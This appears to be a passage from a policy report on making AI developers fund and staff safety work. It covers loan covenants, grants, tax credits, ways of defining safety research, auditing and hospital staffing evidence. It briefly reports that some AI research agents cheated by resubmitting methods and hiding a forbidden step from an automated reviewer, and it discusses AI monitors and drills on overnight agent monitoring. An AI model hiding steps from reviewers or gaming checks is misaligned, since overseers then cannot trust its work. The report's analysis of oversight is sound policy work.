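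But the overall effect of being in an IMF programme, including the loan itself and any aid that followed, was indistinguishable from zero. The model also gives every binding condition equal weight, whether it is a wage cap or a new banking law, so it can't isolate the effect of a condition that protects health staff.

Pan, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *The International Monetary Fund and Neonatal Mortality Rates, 1985-2018*, instead compared countries in the years around their first IMF programme with countries that hadn't entered one by then. Countries that entered a programme had an estimated 10% fewer doctors per 1,000 people and 9% fewer nurses and midwives than they would have had otherwise. Government health spending was also an estimated 9% or so lower, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase. Pan and colleagues call these results only indicative, and their main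 analysis of newborn deaths suggests that the two groups of countries may already have been following different trends before the loans.

The conflict between conditions is more relevant to a frontier developer than the 46% figure, which comes from governments in debt crises. Suppose a loan requires a developer to increase its revenue by half each year and to keep a safety team, and the company falls behind on revenue. Its managers will protect whichever promise they expect the bank to enforce. If the bank has always insisted on the financial targets and forgiven breaches of the safety terms, the managers will take people from the safety team.

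Lenders forgive breaches quite often. The IMF can grant a waiver when a government misses a binding condition, and the titles of documents cited by Stubbs and colleagues suggest that requests were routine. Ghana asked for waivers at its reviews in 2005 and 2006, and Sierra Leone asked in 2006 and 2010. Waivers make sense because a borrower can miss a target through bad luck, but a company that expects one has little reason to treat the condition as binding. The sample covenant would be stronger if the bank had to publish any waiver and the reasons for it.

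### Building the office without the capacity

Borrowers sometimes do exactly what a condition requires without achieving its purpose. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms in poor countries fail, call this isomorphic mimicry. A government sets up an agency that looks like its counterparts in better-run countries but can't do their work.

The IMF's own reports describe a similar problem in Guinea and Mali, where local authorities were given new responsibilities without the people and money needed to carry them out. In the early 2000s Guinea followed IMF advice and moved responsibility for budgets from the capital to the prefectures, so that local officials could respond to local needs. According to Stubbs and colleagues, an IMF mission reported five years later that decentralisation was "insufficient and ineffective" and that health services had got worse.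 Mali had also handed health services to local authorities, and IMF staff later found "insufficient human and financial resources at the local level".

An AI developer could do this without breaking the sample covenant, and its payroll and shift logs would look perfect. It could hire ten well-qualified monitors and keep two on duty all night, but give them a system that displays only a fifth of the agents. It could also give them the power to shut down any agent, but make it clear that using this power would end their careers.

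Private interviews would probably reveal the second problem, but a surprise drill would be better at finding the first. The bank's auditor could start a harmless agent that breaks an obvious company rule at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measure how long the monitors take to stop it. If they haven't noticed after an hour, the company is in breach, however many monitors it employs. This adds an outcome rule to the staffing condition. Such a rule is easier to put in a contract than in a law because the two sides can adjust the drill whenever the company's systems change. Few banks have anyone who knows how to run such a drill, so the bank would have to hire someone.

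### The grant that bought a seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy used a grant to gain influence over safety at OpenAI, but it didn't set a staffing condition. It recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

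OpenAI originally approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything. It expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done". Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant does not mention a minimum number of safety researchers or a safety budget.

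Its means of enforcement were also mild. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years, when it would decide whether to renew. It would then ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing the risks of AI, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. These questions were sensible, but they didn't set a definite standard that OpenAI could fail, as a requirement to employ 15 alignment researchers by the end of 2018 would have.

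A board seat had some advantages over a covenant. Nobody in 2017 knew what a good safety team at an AI company would look like three years later, and a director can respond to problems the contract doesn't cover. Directors also see internal documents that funders don't. But the rest of the board can outvote a single director, whereas a covenant applies regardless of what they think.

It is hard to tell whether the seat made a difference. A comment in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* credits Karnofsky with encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but notes that it is hard to know what a board would have done without a given member. The grant didn't create a lasting guarantee of resources, since OpenAI later broke its compute promise to the Superalignment team.

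OpenAI also didn't depend on the money. According to the same thread, Sam Altman would love to have Open Philanthropy involved but wouldn't mind if it declined. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, OpenAI must instead have been getting the approval of a foundation known for its concern about AI risk. Approval also gives a funder leverage, since the funder can withdraw it publicly, but the funder may be embarrassed to admit that it was wrong to endorse the company.

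Personal ties can make it harder for a funder to enforce its conditions. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation listed its existing relationships among the advantages of the partnership. They probably made it easier to exchange information, but they would also have made it more awkward to withhold $10 million over an unfilled post.

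A grant restricted to safety research might not have increased the number of safety researchers at OpenAI. If Open Philanthropy had paid for 20 of them, OpenAI could have moved its own safety money to other projects and ended up with the same number as before. To prevent this, the foundation would have needed a second condition requiring OpenAI to spend at least as much of its own money on safety as it had the previous year.

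### A tax credit for extra safety research

A proposed American tax credit includes a condition of that kind. In March 2025, Axios reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would ask Republicans in Congress to include the credit in a large budget bill. The group proposed a financial incentive because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes a 25% tax credit that companies developing frontier models could claim on their research into AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish the findings, and maintain a public plan for what it would do if its models became dangerous. The Treasury and the tax authority would check the claims.

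Haykel's example is a company with $1 billion in income and $40 million in qualifying research. The company could treat a quarter of that research spending, $10 million, as tax-exempt income. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the exemption would save it $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent on research. A true 25% tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

The example also seems to apply the 25% to all of the year's research, not only the increase. If a company raises its spending from $40 million to $44 million, a true credit on the whole amount costs the government $11 million in tax for $4 million of additional research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $1 million, but it would be a weaker incentive, because the company would still pay three quarters of the cost of any new research and most of the benefit would go to other people.

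Comparing each year with the one before would let companies collect the credit without doing more research over time. A company that spent $40 million every year would get nothing, but if it alternated between $30 million and $50 million, it could claim $12.5 million every second year for the same average spending. Congress could prevent this by requiring companies to spend more than in their highest previous year, although a company that had just finished an unusually large project might then give up on the credit.

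The credit would cover eight broad areas, including privacy, fairness and collaboration between humans and AI, so a company could qualify without increasing its work on catastrophic risks. The requirement to publish would at least let outsiders see what the public had paid for. A developer that makes a loss has no tax to reduce, so Haykel suggests the government could pay it the credit in cash or let it sell the credit to another company.

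A tax credit can't guarantee safety research, because a company can decline it, but companies have little reason to lobby against it. It could also increase safety work at companies that are willing to do more but worry about the cost. These include at least some of the frontier developers, if their public statements are sincere.

### Whether any funder has enough leverage

A funder can't demand more than it would cost the company to get the money elsewhere. If a lender offers an amount *L* at interest rate *r*, and the best offer without safety terms has the rate *r*′, then refusing the safety terms costs the company

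*L* × (*r*′ − *r*)

a year. For the $2 billion loan at 6%, with a competing offer at 6.4%, this comes to $8 million. Ten monitors cost $10 million, so the company takes the other loan. If nobody else will lend at less than 9%, refusing costs $60 million, and the company hires the monitors.

Frontier developers now have many other sources of money. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the rate the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have lasted less than 15 hours. To have the same influence over a frontier developer today, a foundation would have to make a far larger grant.

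Investors who refuse to buy a listed company's shares have even less effect. Most buyers get these shares from other investors, so the company loses no money if one buyer refuses. Large shareholders can still vote, but they would have to persuade others to put safety staffing ahead of profits.

Commercial lenders have enough money, but they care about accidents mainly as a threat to repayment. If a bank thinks there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that would bankrupt the developer and wipe out the bank's $2 billion loan, it expects to lose $20 million a year. A safety team that halved the risk would be worth $10 million a year to the bank. That is a real incentive and might justify the ten monitors. But the $10 million leaves out harm to anyone else, and an accident that killed thousands of people would cost the bank no more than an ordinary bankruptcy.

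Governments have large budgets and a reason to care about the public, and they control some things that developers can't easily buy elsewhere. For example, a government that built a large computing centre could offer time on it for safety research. It could require each company to keep its own safety compute at the previous year's level, so that companies couldn't use the public chips to free up their own for other work. The offer would appeal most to smaller developers, and the largest could probably ignore it.

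Conditions in government contracts might reach the largest companies too. A ministry that buys AI services could require the supplier to meet a staffing baseline across its whole business, as NIH's draft would do for institutions with NIH grants. In the United States, the Constitution limits how far funding conditions can extend. NIH can ask for this because many universities could hardly run their medical research without its grants, but a developer that earned 2% of its revenue from the government might give up the contract.

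If investors lost their enthusiasm for AI and developers had to compete for money, they would accept terms from lenders that they would reject now. Developers would also be most tempted to cut safety teams then, so a covenant protecting those teams would be especially useful. But lenders might be worried enough about repayment to want the cuts themselves, much as the IMF's concern for budgets led it to limit government wage bills, which paid for nurses.

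It would therefore be better to agree on the covenant before the company runs short of money and either side is under pressure. A lender could make this easier by having the covenant take effect only if the company's cash falls below a set level, such as a year's spending. A company that expects to stay above that level should find the promise easy to make.

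## Can safety work be defined, counted and checked?

Safety research is harder to count than ten people on a bank's monitoring rota, because nobody disputes what those ten people are there to do. Every part of Becker's California bill, including the minimum share, the public reports and the outside checks, depends on what counts as safety.

A law could count as safety work whatever a company's safety teams do, or every project whose stated purpose is to reduce harm. It could list types of research that qualify. It could also count recorded hours of staff time and computer use on safety tasks anywhere in the company.

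### Four definitions and four hard cases

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Their work might reveal that a model is lying, but it might also show engineers why the model is bad at arithmetic. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a fund for alignment research, treats interpretability as dual-use and accepts that there is no standard way to separate alignment from capability.

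Training a model to follow instructions raises the same problem more sharply. An agent that does what it is told is less likely to delete files its user wanted to keep, and it is also a better product. Cybersecurity staff protect dangerous models from theft, but they also protect trade secrets and office laptops. Before a release, some testers check whether the model can help make a biological weapon, and others check ordinary skills such as filling in a spreadsheet.

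| What counts | Interpretability | Instruction following | Cybersecurity | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by safety teams | Yes, if a safety team does it | Only if the company puts the work under its safety chief | No, if security is a separate department | Only the safety team's own tests |
| Projects with a safety purpose | Depends on the project plan | Depends on the project plan | Yes for model files, probably not for laptops | Yes for dangerous abilities, no for spreadsheets |
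| Listed types of research | Yes, even if it mainly improves products | Yes, if the list has "alignment" with no definition | No, because it isn't research | Only if the law lists it |
| Time spent on safety tasks | Researchers divide their hours | Nobody can divide the hours sensibly | Engineers log their hours on model files | Testers log their hours on dangerous abilities |

The team definition is the easiest for an inspector to check, but also the easiest for a company to abuse, because the company can redraw its organisation chart. It also leaves out a product engineer who spends a month making agents easier to shut down. The purpose definition would include that engineer, but it is harder to check because the company writes its own project plans and most work on a model has more than one purpose.

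A list of topics is more predictable, and outsiders have already sorted research this way. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic. It included technical research that could help to build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The count shows which topics the companies published on, but not how much work went into each, because a paper that took two people a month counts the same as one that took twenty people a year.

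Counting papers also leaves out research that companies don't publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that AI researchers published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. A regulator who counted papers could conclude that a company was neglecting safety when it was only publishing less of its work.

Counting time is the best way to handle people who do several jobs, although it relies on them to recall and report honestly how they split their week. A workable law would probably list the tasks that count as safety work and measure the hours and compute spent on them. It would still need a rule for work that serves both safety and another purpose.

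In its own compute figures, Anthropic counts work that serves both safety and capabilities as capability research. Under that rule, a company can't raise its safety share by claiming that its product work also benefits safety. But it also gets no credit for interpretability research that serves both purposes, so it might do less of it. A regulator could avoid this by having companies report mixed work separately. If 4% of a company's research compute went to clearly safety-focused work and 9% to mixed work, readers would know that the true safety share was between 4% and 13%.

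### What research on "safetywashing" found

Some researchers have tried to identify safety work by measuring its effects instead of arguing about its purpose. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that safety research should improve the balance between a model's safety and its capabilities. Research that makes a model more capable, and safer only as a by-product, doesn't qualify. Work on detecting unusual inputs can qualify, because researchers have improved detection without making models much more capable in general.

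Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Safetywashing*. They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. Then they ranked the models by that score and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and one near zero means they are unrelated.

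At the time, many people judged how well a model was aligned by how much users liked its answers. Two tests of this kind, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench measured general capability about as well as an ordinary capability test did, even though it was used to measure alignment. A company could train a bigger model, get a higher MT-Bench score and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

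By their standard, most training in instruction following would not count as safety work. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that it should count, arguing that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that people can direct precisely is also more useful to someone who wants to cause great harm. But excluding all such training would go too far, since teaching an agent to obey the instruction "don't touch the customer database" looks like safety work on any sensible definition.

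The test also can't show whether a single project is safety work. Suppose larger models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) better than small ones do. Scores on a jailbreak benchmark would correlate strongly with capability, but a team that made one model harder to jailbreak without making it more capable would still have done safety work.

The Pigouvian proposal's fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability was below a set threshold, but a project that hasn't started has no results to measure. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be unrelated to capability, so the fund couldn't rely on expert guesses either. It could pay in stages and stop if the results showed too high a correlation, but it would already have spent the money for the first stage.

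More recent work has found problems with the safety tests themselves. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. The three tests that most models completed ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent goes in carrying out harmful tasks. But on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

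R-Judge's main score can also reward a model that does no thinking. If a share *p* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets a score of

2*p* / (1 + *p*)

In R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that labelled every record unsafe would therefore get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. A company required to prove its safety work by raising this score could do so by making a low-scoring model label every record unsafe.

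Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, they seemed to find a trade-off between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator looking for patterns among their latest models could easily find one that wasn't real.

A better test for a project would compare the same model before and after. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did roughly this for ten faults, including deception and flattery. For each fault they measured a small model's behaviour, trained the model with a new method and measured its behaviour again, partly with a test that was not used to develop the method. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

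A regulator would also need the opposite check, for methods that greatly improve the model's general abilities. IFEval, one of the three ability tests Chen and colleagues used, measures instruction following, so they too treated that skill mainly as a capability. But a before-and-after test only suits work that changes a model. It can't classify interpretability research that produces an explanation, or the work of staff who monitor agents overnight.

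### One company, five safety shares

Even with an agreed definition, a company's safety share depends heavily on which measure the drafter chooses. The table below uses an invented company whose safety staff include policy specialists and people who review conversations. These employees earn less than the company's star engineers and use few chips. The last column shows the effect of relabeling one project.

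| Measure | Whole company | Safety | Safety share | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,000 | 240 | 12% | 15% |
| Payroll | $1 billion | $80 million | 8% | 12% |
| Research budget | $5 billion | $250 million | 5% | 23% |
| Research compute | 100,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 4% | 24% |
| All compute | 160,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 2.5% | 15% |

Before any relabelling, safety accounts for 12% of the company's staff but 2.5% of its chips, so the company can truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second.

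The relabelled project has a team of 60 that trains models to follow instructions. It costs $40 million in pay, uses 20,000 chips and takes $900 million of the research budget. The company now calls the project alignment, but the work has not changed. If the law required 15% of research compute to go to safety, relabelling would move the company from well below the requirement to comfortably above it.

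The share of staff rises by only a quarter, while the share of research compute rises sixfold. Even if compute logs are accurate, a few large projects can use most of a company's chips, so mislabeling one of them can greatly distort the compute share. This concentration also helps the auditor, who has only a few large projects' labels to check.

A company can also raise its safety share by shrinking the total it is measured against. If it reclassified half of its research chips as "product testing", the original 4,000 safety chips would be 8% of research compute instead of 4%. Measuring against all compute prevents this, because reclassified chips still count toward the total. But the share then falls as customer use grows. If the chips that serve customers increased from 60,000 to 140,000, the same safety work would drop from 2.5% of all compute to 1.7%. That might be reasonable if more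 customers mean more danger, but lawmakers should choose it deliberately.

Companies that publish accounts face a similar problem when they reclassify costs, and they usually restate earlier figures to match. A regulator could require the same for safety figures. The company in the table would then have to report that its share was 24% last year too, so the relabelling would not look like growth. It would still pass a 15% minimum, though, unless the regulator could reject the new label.

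### When AI systems do the research

Headcount becomes a less informative measure of safety work as AI systems do more of the research. Two developers might each employ 100 safety researchers, but if one gives each researcher 50 AI agents and the other gives them none, the two teams will do very different amounts of work.

Chen and colleagues used teams of five AI agents, which read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven, the best AI method removed more of the fault than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

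Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Existing tests could also already measure the faults, so the result doesn't show that agents can do the most difficult alignment research. The price matters more for a resource rule. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though the agents also needed chips to train the models.

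A payroll share would therefore give odd results. If a developer replaced ten safety researchers with $3 million worth of AI agents, the safety share of its payroll would fall, even if the agents did far more research. A developer that kept the ten researchers but gave all its agents to its capability teams would report a higher share.

Compute is a more sensible measure of AI labour, but the company has to set up records first. When an agent starts work, the company's system would attach a project label to it and record the chip time needed to run it. The system would add the chip time for every experiment the agent started. Any agents that the first agent created would inherit its label. At the end of the quarter, the company would divide the chip time under safety labels by the total chip time for its AI-run research.

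Leaving out the experiments would make the figure nearly meaningless. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each attempt used a high-end chip for about half an hour of training, in addition to the chips that ran the agent. An agent working on a much larger model could start a training run that uses thousands of times more compute than the agent itself.

The amount of work done in an hour of chip time also depends on the model. A developer could give its capability researchers the newest model and its safety researchers last year's, and still report that both groups had equal compute. The records should therefore include which model did the work. They could also miss agents switching between tasks, since an agent labeled as doing safety work might spend the afternoon speeding up the company's training code.

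Some of what agents do under a safety label also shouldn't count as safety work. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer. A compute log would still record the hours spent on those runs as safety research.

A staffing floor therefore no longer measures how much research a company does, but it can still guarantee enough people to check the agents' work. The floor should then depend on how many agents there are to check, as the number of monitors did in the sample covenant.

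Outsiders currently know little about this. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information about automated research stays inside the companies. They want companies to publish more about how far their research is automated, but they don't want the law to require it. A rule setting a minimum share of AI labour would have to give the regulator at least confidential access to company records, because the regulator can't enforce a percentage that a company may decline to calculate.

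### Checking the figures

Suppose an auditor visits the invented company after the relabelling. It reports 300 safety staff and 24,000 safety chips.

The auditor would probably start with payroll. If 300 people received a salary in every month of the quarter, the company can't have borrowed them for the day of the count. Inventing staff would also mean falsifying pay and tax records, which is far more serious than rounding up a number on a form. But payroll records don't show how people spent their time.

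Job descriptions help narrow this down. The auditor can see that 12 people test for dangerous abilities and 10 monitor agents, and can ask the company to publish the total for each task. This breakdown makes a relabelled team much easier to spot, because 60 people would suddenly appear under "instruction following". However, the company can rewrite a job description in an afternoon, and many staff are doing different work from what theirs describes within months.

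Project ledgers record what the company spent on each project and when it approved the money. An auditor can compare this year's ledger with last year's and find the instruction-following project under its old name. New projects are harder to check because they have no earlier label to compare.

The ledger can also show money that the company promised to safety and then spent elsewhere. To prevent this, a regulator could require the company to pay the set amount into a one-way account. The company could withdraw the money only for approved safety work, and anything left at the end of the year might go to independent researchers but could not return to the company. The company would then gain nothing by underspending, but it could still relabel other work as safety work, and managers would be tempted to spend the last of the money on anything that qualifies.

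Compute logs come closest to a complete record, but the auditor can't read every job, so the sampling method matters a great deal. If the company ran 500 jobs under safety labels and one was the relabelled project, a random sample of 30 jobs would have only a 6% chance of including it. The auditor should sample random hours of chip time instead. The project uses 20,000 of the 24,000 safety chips, so each pick has an 83% chance of landing on it.

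Somebody then has to decide whether the job is safety work. Chen and colleagues built a system that could offer a way to do this at scale. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and the system locked the text before any results came in. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and blocked the run if they differed in any important way. Any change to the code required new approval.

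A regulator could require the same for large safety jobs. This would catch a company that described one experiment and ran another. It wouldn't determine whether an honestly described instruction-following project counts as safety work. It would also miss chips that the company left out of the logs, such as rented ones in another company's data centre, so the auditor should compare the logged total with electricity use and supplier invoices.

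Interviews can fill in what the records leave out. An auditor who asks twenty safety researchers what they did last week will soon learn whether a "safety" team spends its time improving the company's coding assistant. Most researchers know only their own part of the company, and some will worry that talking could put their jobs or shares at risk. The interviews should be private, and the auditor should choose whom to interview.

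Whistleblowers may know about problems that auditors wouldn't think to ask about. California's expert panel wants to extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. That would especially help regulators learn about cuts to safety resources, because the people who can best describe deep cuts to a team have often just left it. However, regulators can't rely on whistleblowers to come forward, and a lack of reports isn't evidence that nothing is wrong.

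An unannounced visit shows what happens on a day the company didn't prepare for. It works well for monitoring, since a visitor can see whether the right people are at their screens, but a visitor learns very little about research by watching people look at code.

### Who does the checking

California's two new laws, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors, regulate the people who would do this work. Nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The state must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

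The first law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state to consider whether an organisation can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise and is independent of the company it assesses. That company may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Developers have some reason to hire one voluntarily, because a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from a model, although the audit doesn't decide the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor.

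AB 1405 has stricter rules on personal conflicts. Auditors may not check systems they helped build, and an auditing firm may not assign someone who was responsible for the same work at the company during the previous twelve months. The audit report must describe what the auditor couldn't see, including gaps in access, and the auditor must keep the evidence for ten years.

The rules are looser about auditors moving to the companies they audit. An early draft of the bill would have barred them from taking a job at the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A junior auditor who hopes to join OpenAI therefore has to wait until the audit is over, but still has a reason to be agreeable during it.

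Neither law was written with safety budgets in mind. Both define an AI audit as a check on the controls a company needs for an AI system or model in order to comply with state law. It's unclear whether a check on how many people the company employs would qualify. If Becker's bill passes, it should say whether such a check counts as an audit.

The job also calls for two kinds of auditor. An accountant can check payroll, invoices and ledgers but probably can't tell an interpretability experiment from a product improvement, while an AI evaluator may be able to tell them apart but not check the accounts. AB 1405 allows mixed teams because it requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills between them. It also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting.

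AI evaluators are scarcer than accountants. Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every leading company in depth. Guidelines described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) recommend expertise in everything from cybersecurity to mental health, and audits that also examine the incentives inside companies. Checking a safety share requires less than that, and if accountants did the counting, evaluators could spend their time on the disputed labels.

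The few evaluators who exist depend on the companies' goodwill for access, which creates the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to state senators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Refusing fees wouldn't remove this pressure, because evaluators would still need the companies to give them access.

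Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. SB 813 bans auditors' fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a company from hiring a friendlier auditor the next year. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

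Even if a pool pays the auditors, each company may still choose its own. California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or expertise. An auditor has much less reason to please the company if the state decides who gets next year's work. The state could also assign a different auditor every two years, so that the new one would have no earlier approval to defend.

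If the state assigned auditors, a governor could play favourites. Choosing them at random from a list would prevent that, but only if the list is long enough. With three qualified groups and five large developers, the companies would soon know every group well. The company would still control what the auditor sees day to day. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators proposed in a signed letter that companies admit several groups, give them the same access as their own safety staff and let them decide what to publish.

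The auditor's findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company. Under the panel's plan, licensed verifiers would give their unredacted findings to the state, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Who receives the report matters for a minimum share because a company that already knows it fell short learns nothing new from the report.

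Compulsory audits may still lead to less useful discussions than voluntary ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they assess themselves only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both could be right, depending on what is being audited. A company's reluctance to do more than the minimum matters less in a count of staff or chips, where the auditor is only checking that minimum, than in a search for unknown dangers.

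### Which conditions are ready to enforce

An auditor could check some conditions now. A named safety post is the easiest to check, because the contract, the board minutes and a private interview show who holds it and what they may do. The auditor can't be sure that the holder could stop a release in practice until a holder tries. A minimum number of staff for monitoring or testing is also practical to check, if the rule lists the tasks and the auditor sees payroll and shift records for the whole quarter.

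A regulator or funder should also be able to set a minimum amount of compute for one specific safeguard. OpenAI already calculates how much compute its monitoring uses, so it must have records of this in some form. An auditor would need access to those records and a way to confirm the total number of chips.

A rule requiring a minimum share of resources for all safety work is not yet workable. An auditor can check the arithmetic, but the invented company's safety share of research compute was either 4% or 24% depending on one label, and there is no accepted test for deciding which figure is right. Until there is, a regulator could enforce a minimum only for work that almost everyone agrees is safety, and could collect figures on mixed work separately. That minimum would have to be lower than the one-third or 15% usually discussed, because it would cover less work.

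Comparing companies is even harder because each now uses its own categories, so Anthropic's 6% and a rival's 10% could describe the same amount of work. A shared list of tasks would fix much of this problem, and lawmakers could require one well before they require any particular percentage.

AI labour can be only partly measured. A developer can already record the chip time its safety agents use, and an auditor could check those records. But nobody has a good way to measure how much research an hour of that time produces, and the amount changes with every new model.

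## Do minimum staffing rules improve safety?

An auditor can already check whether a developer employs ten people to monitor its AI agents, but requiring ten is only worthwhile if they prevent more harm than five would. The best evidence on minimum staffing rules comes from hospitals, which treat enough patients for researchers to detect a change in the death rate.

### Nurse ratios in California and Queensland

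In 1999 California passed a law to limit the number of patients per nurse, and the limits took effect in January 2004. A nurse on an ordinary medical or surgical ward may care for at most five patients, and a nurse in intensive care for at most two.

*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) compared California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no such mandate, using a 2006 survey of 22,336 nurses at 604 hospitals. On medical and surgical wards, the average nurse had 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania.

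Aiken and colleagues then looked at deaths among 1.1 million surgical patients, adjusting for age, illness, type of surgery and type of hospital. For each additional patient per nurse, the odds of a patient dying in hospital within 30 days were 13% higher in California, 10% higher in New Jersey and 6% higher in Pennsylvania. They calculated that California's staffing levels would have prevented 222 of 1,598 surgical deaths in New Jersey and 264 of 2,479 in Pennsylvania.

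This study only compares different hospitals at one point in time. A hospital that can afford more nurses may also have newer equipment and better managers, which could explain why fewer of its patients die. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) instead followed 294 California hospitals from 2000 to 2006. The half with more than five patients per nurse before the law had to change much more than the others. The main outcome was "failure to rescue", the death rate among patients with a serious complication such as pneumonia or sepsis. The table compares 2000–2002 with 2005–2006.

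| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse | Change in failure to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 to 4.71 | 17.7% to 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 to 4.27 | 17.1% to 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 to 3.90 | 16.8% to 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 to 3.45 | 16.0% to 12.7% |

The law clearly changed staffing. But the hospitals that added the most nurses improved by 2.2 percentage points, while those that added none improved by 3.3. Care was getting better everywhere, and a more formal analysis also found no sign that the law had contributed. The published version, *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (2012), reached the same conclusion.

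In July 2016, Queensland, Australia, began requiring 27 public hospitals to have an average of one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but didn't have to meet the ratios. The study covered about 232,000 patients before the change and 257,000 two years after it.

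At the hospitals with ratios, the odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). At the others they rose by 7%, although that could have been chance (95% confidence interval from a 3% fall to a 17% rise). Shorter stays and fewer readmissions at the hospitals with ratios saved more than twice the cost of the additional nurses. *RN4CAST Australia* (2021), a presentation by Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, estimates that the ratios prevented 145 deaths.

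### Why the hospital studies disagree

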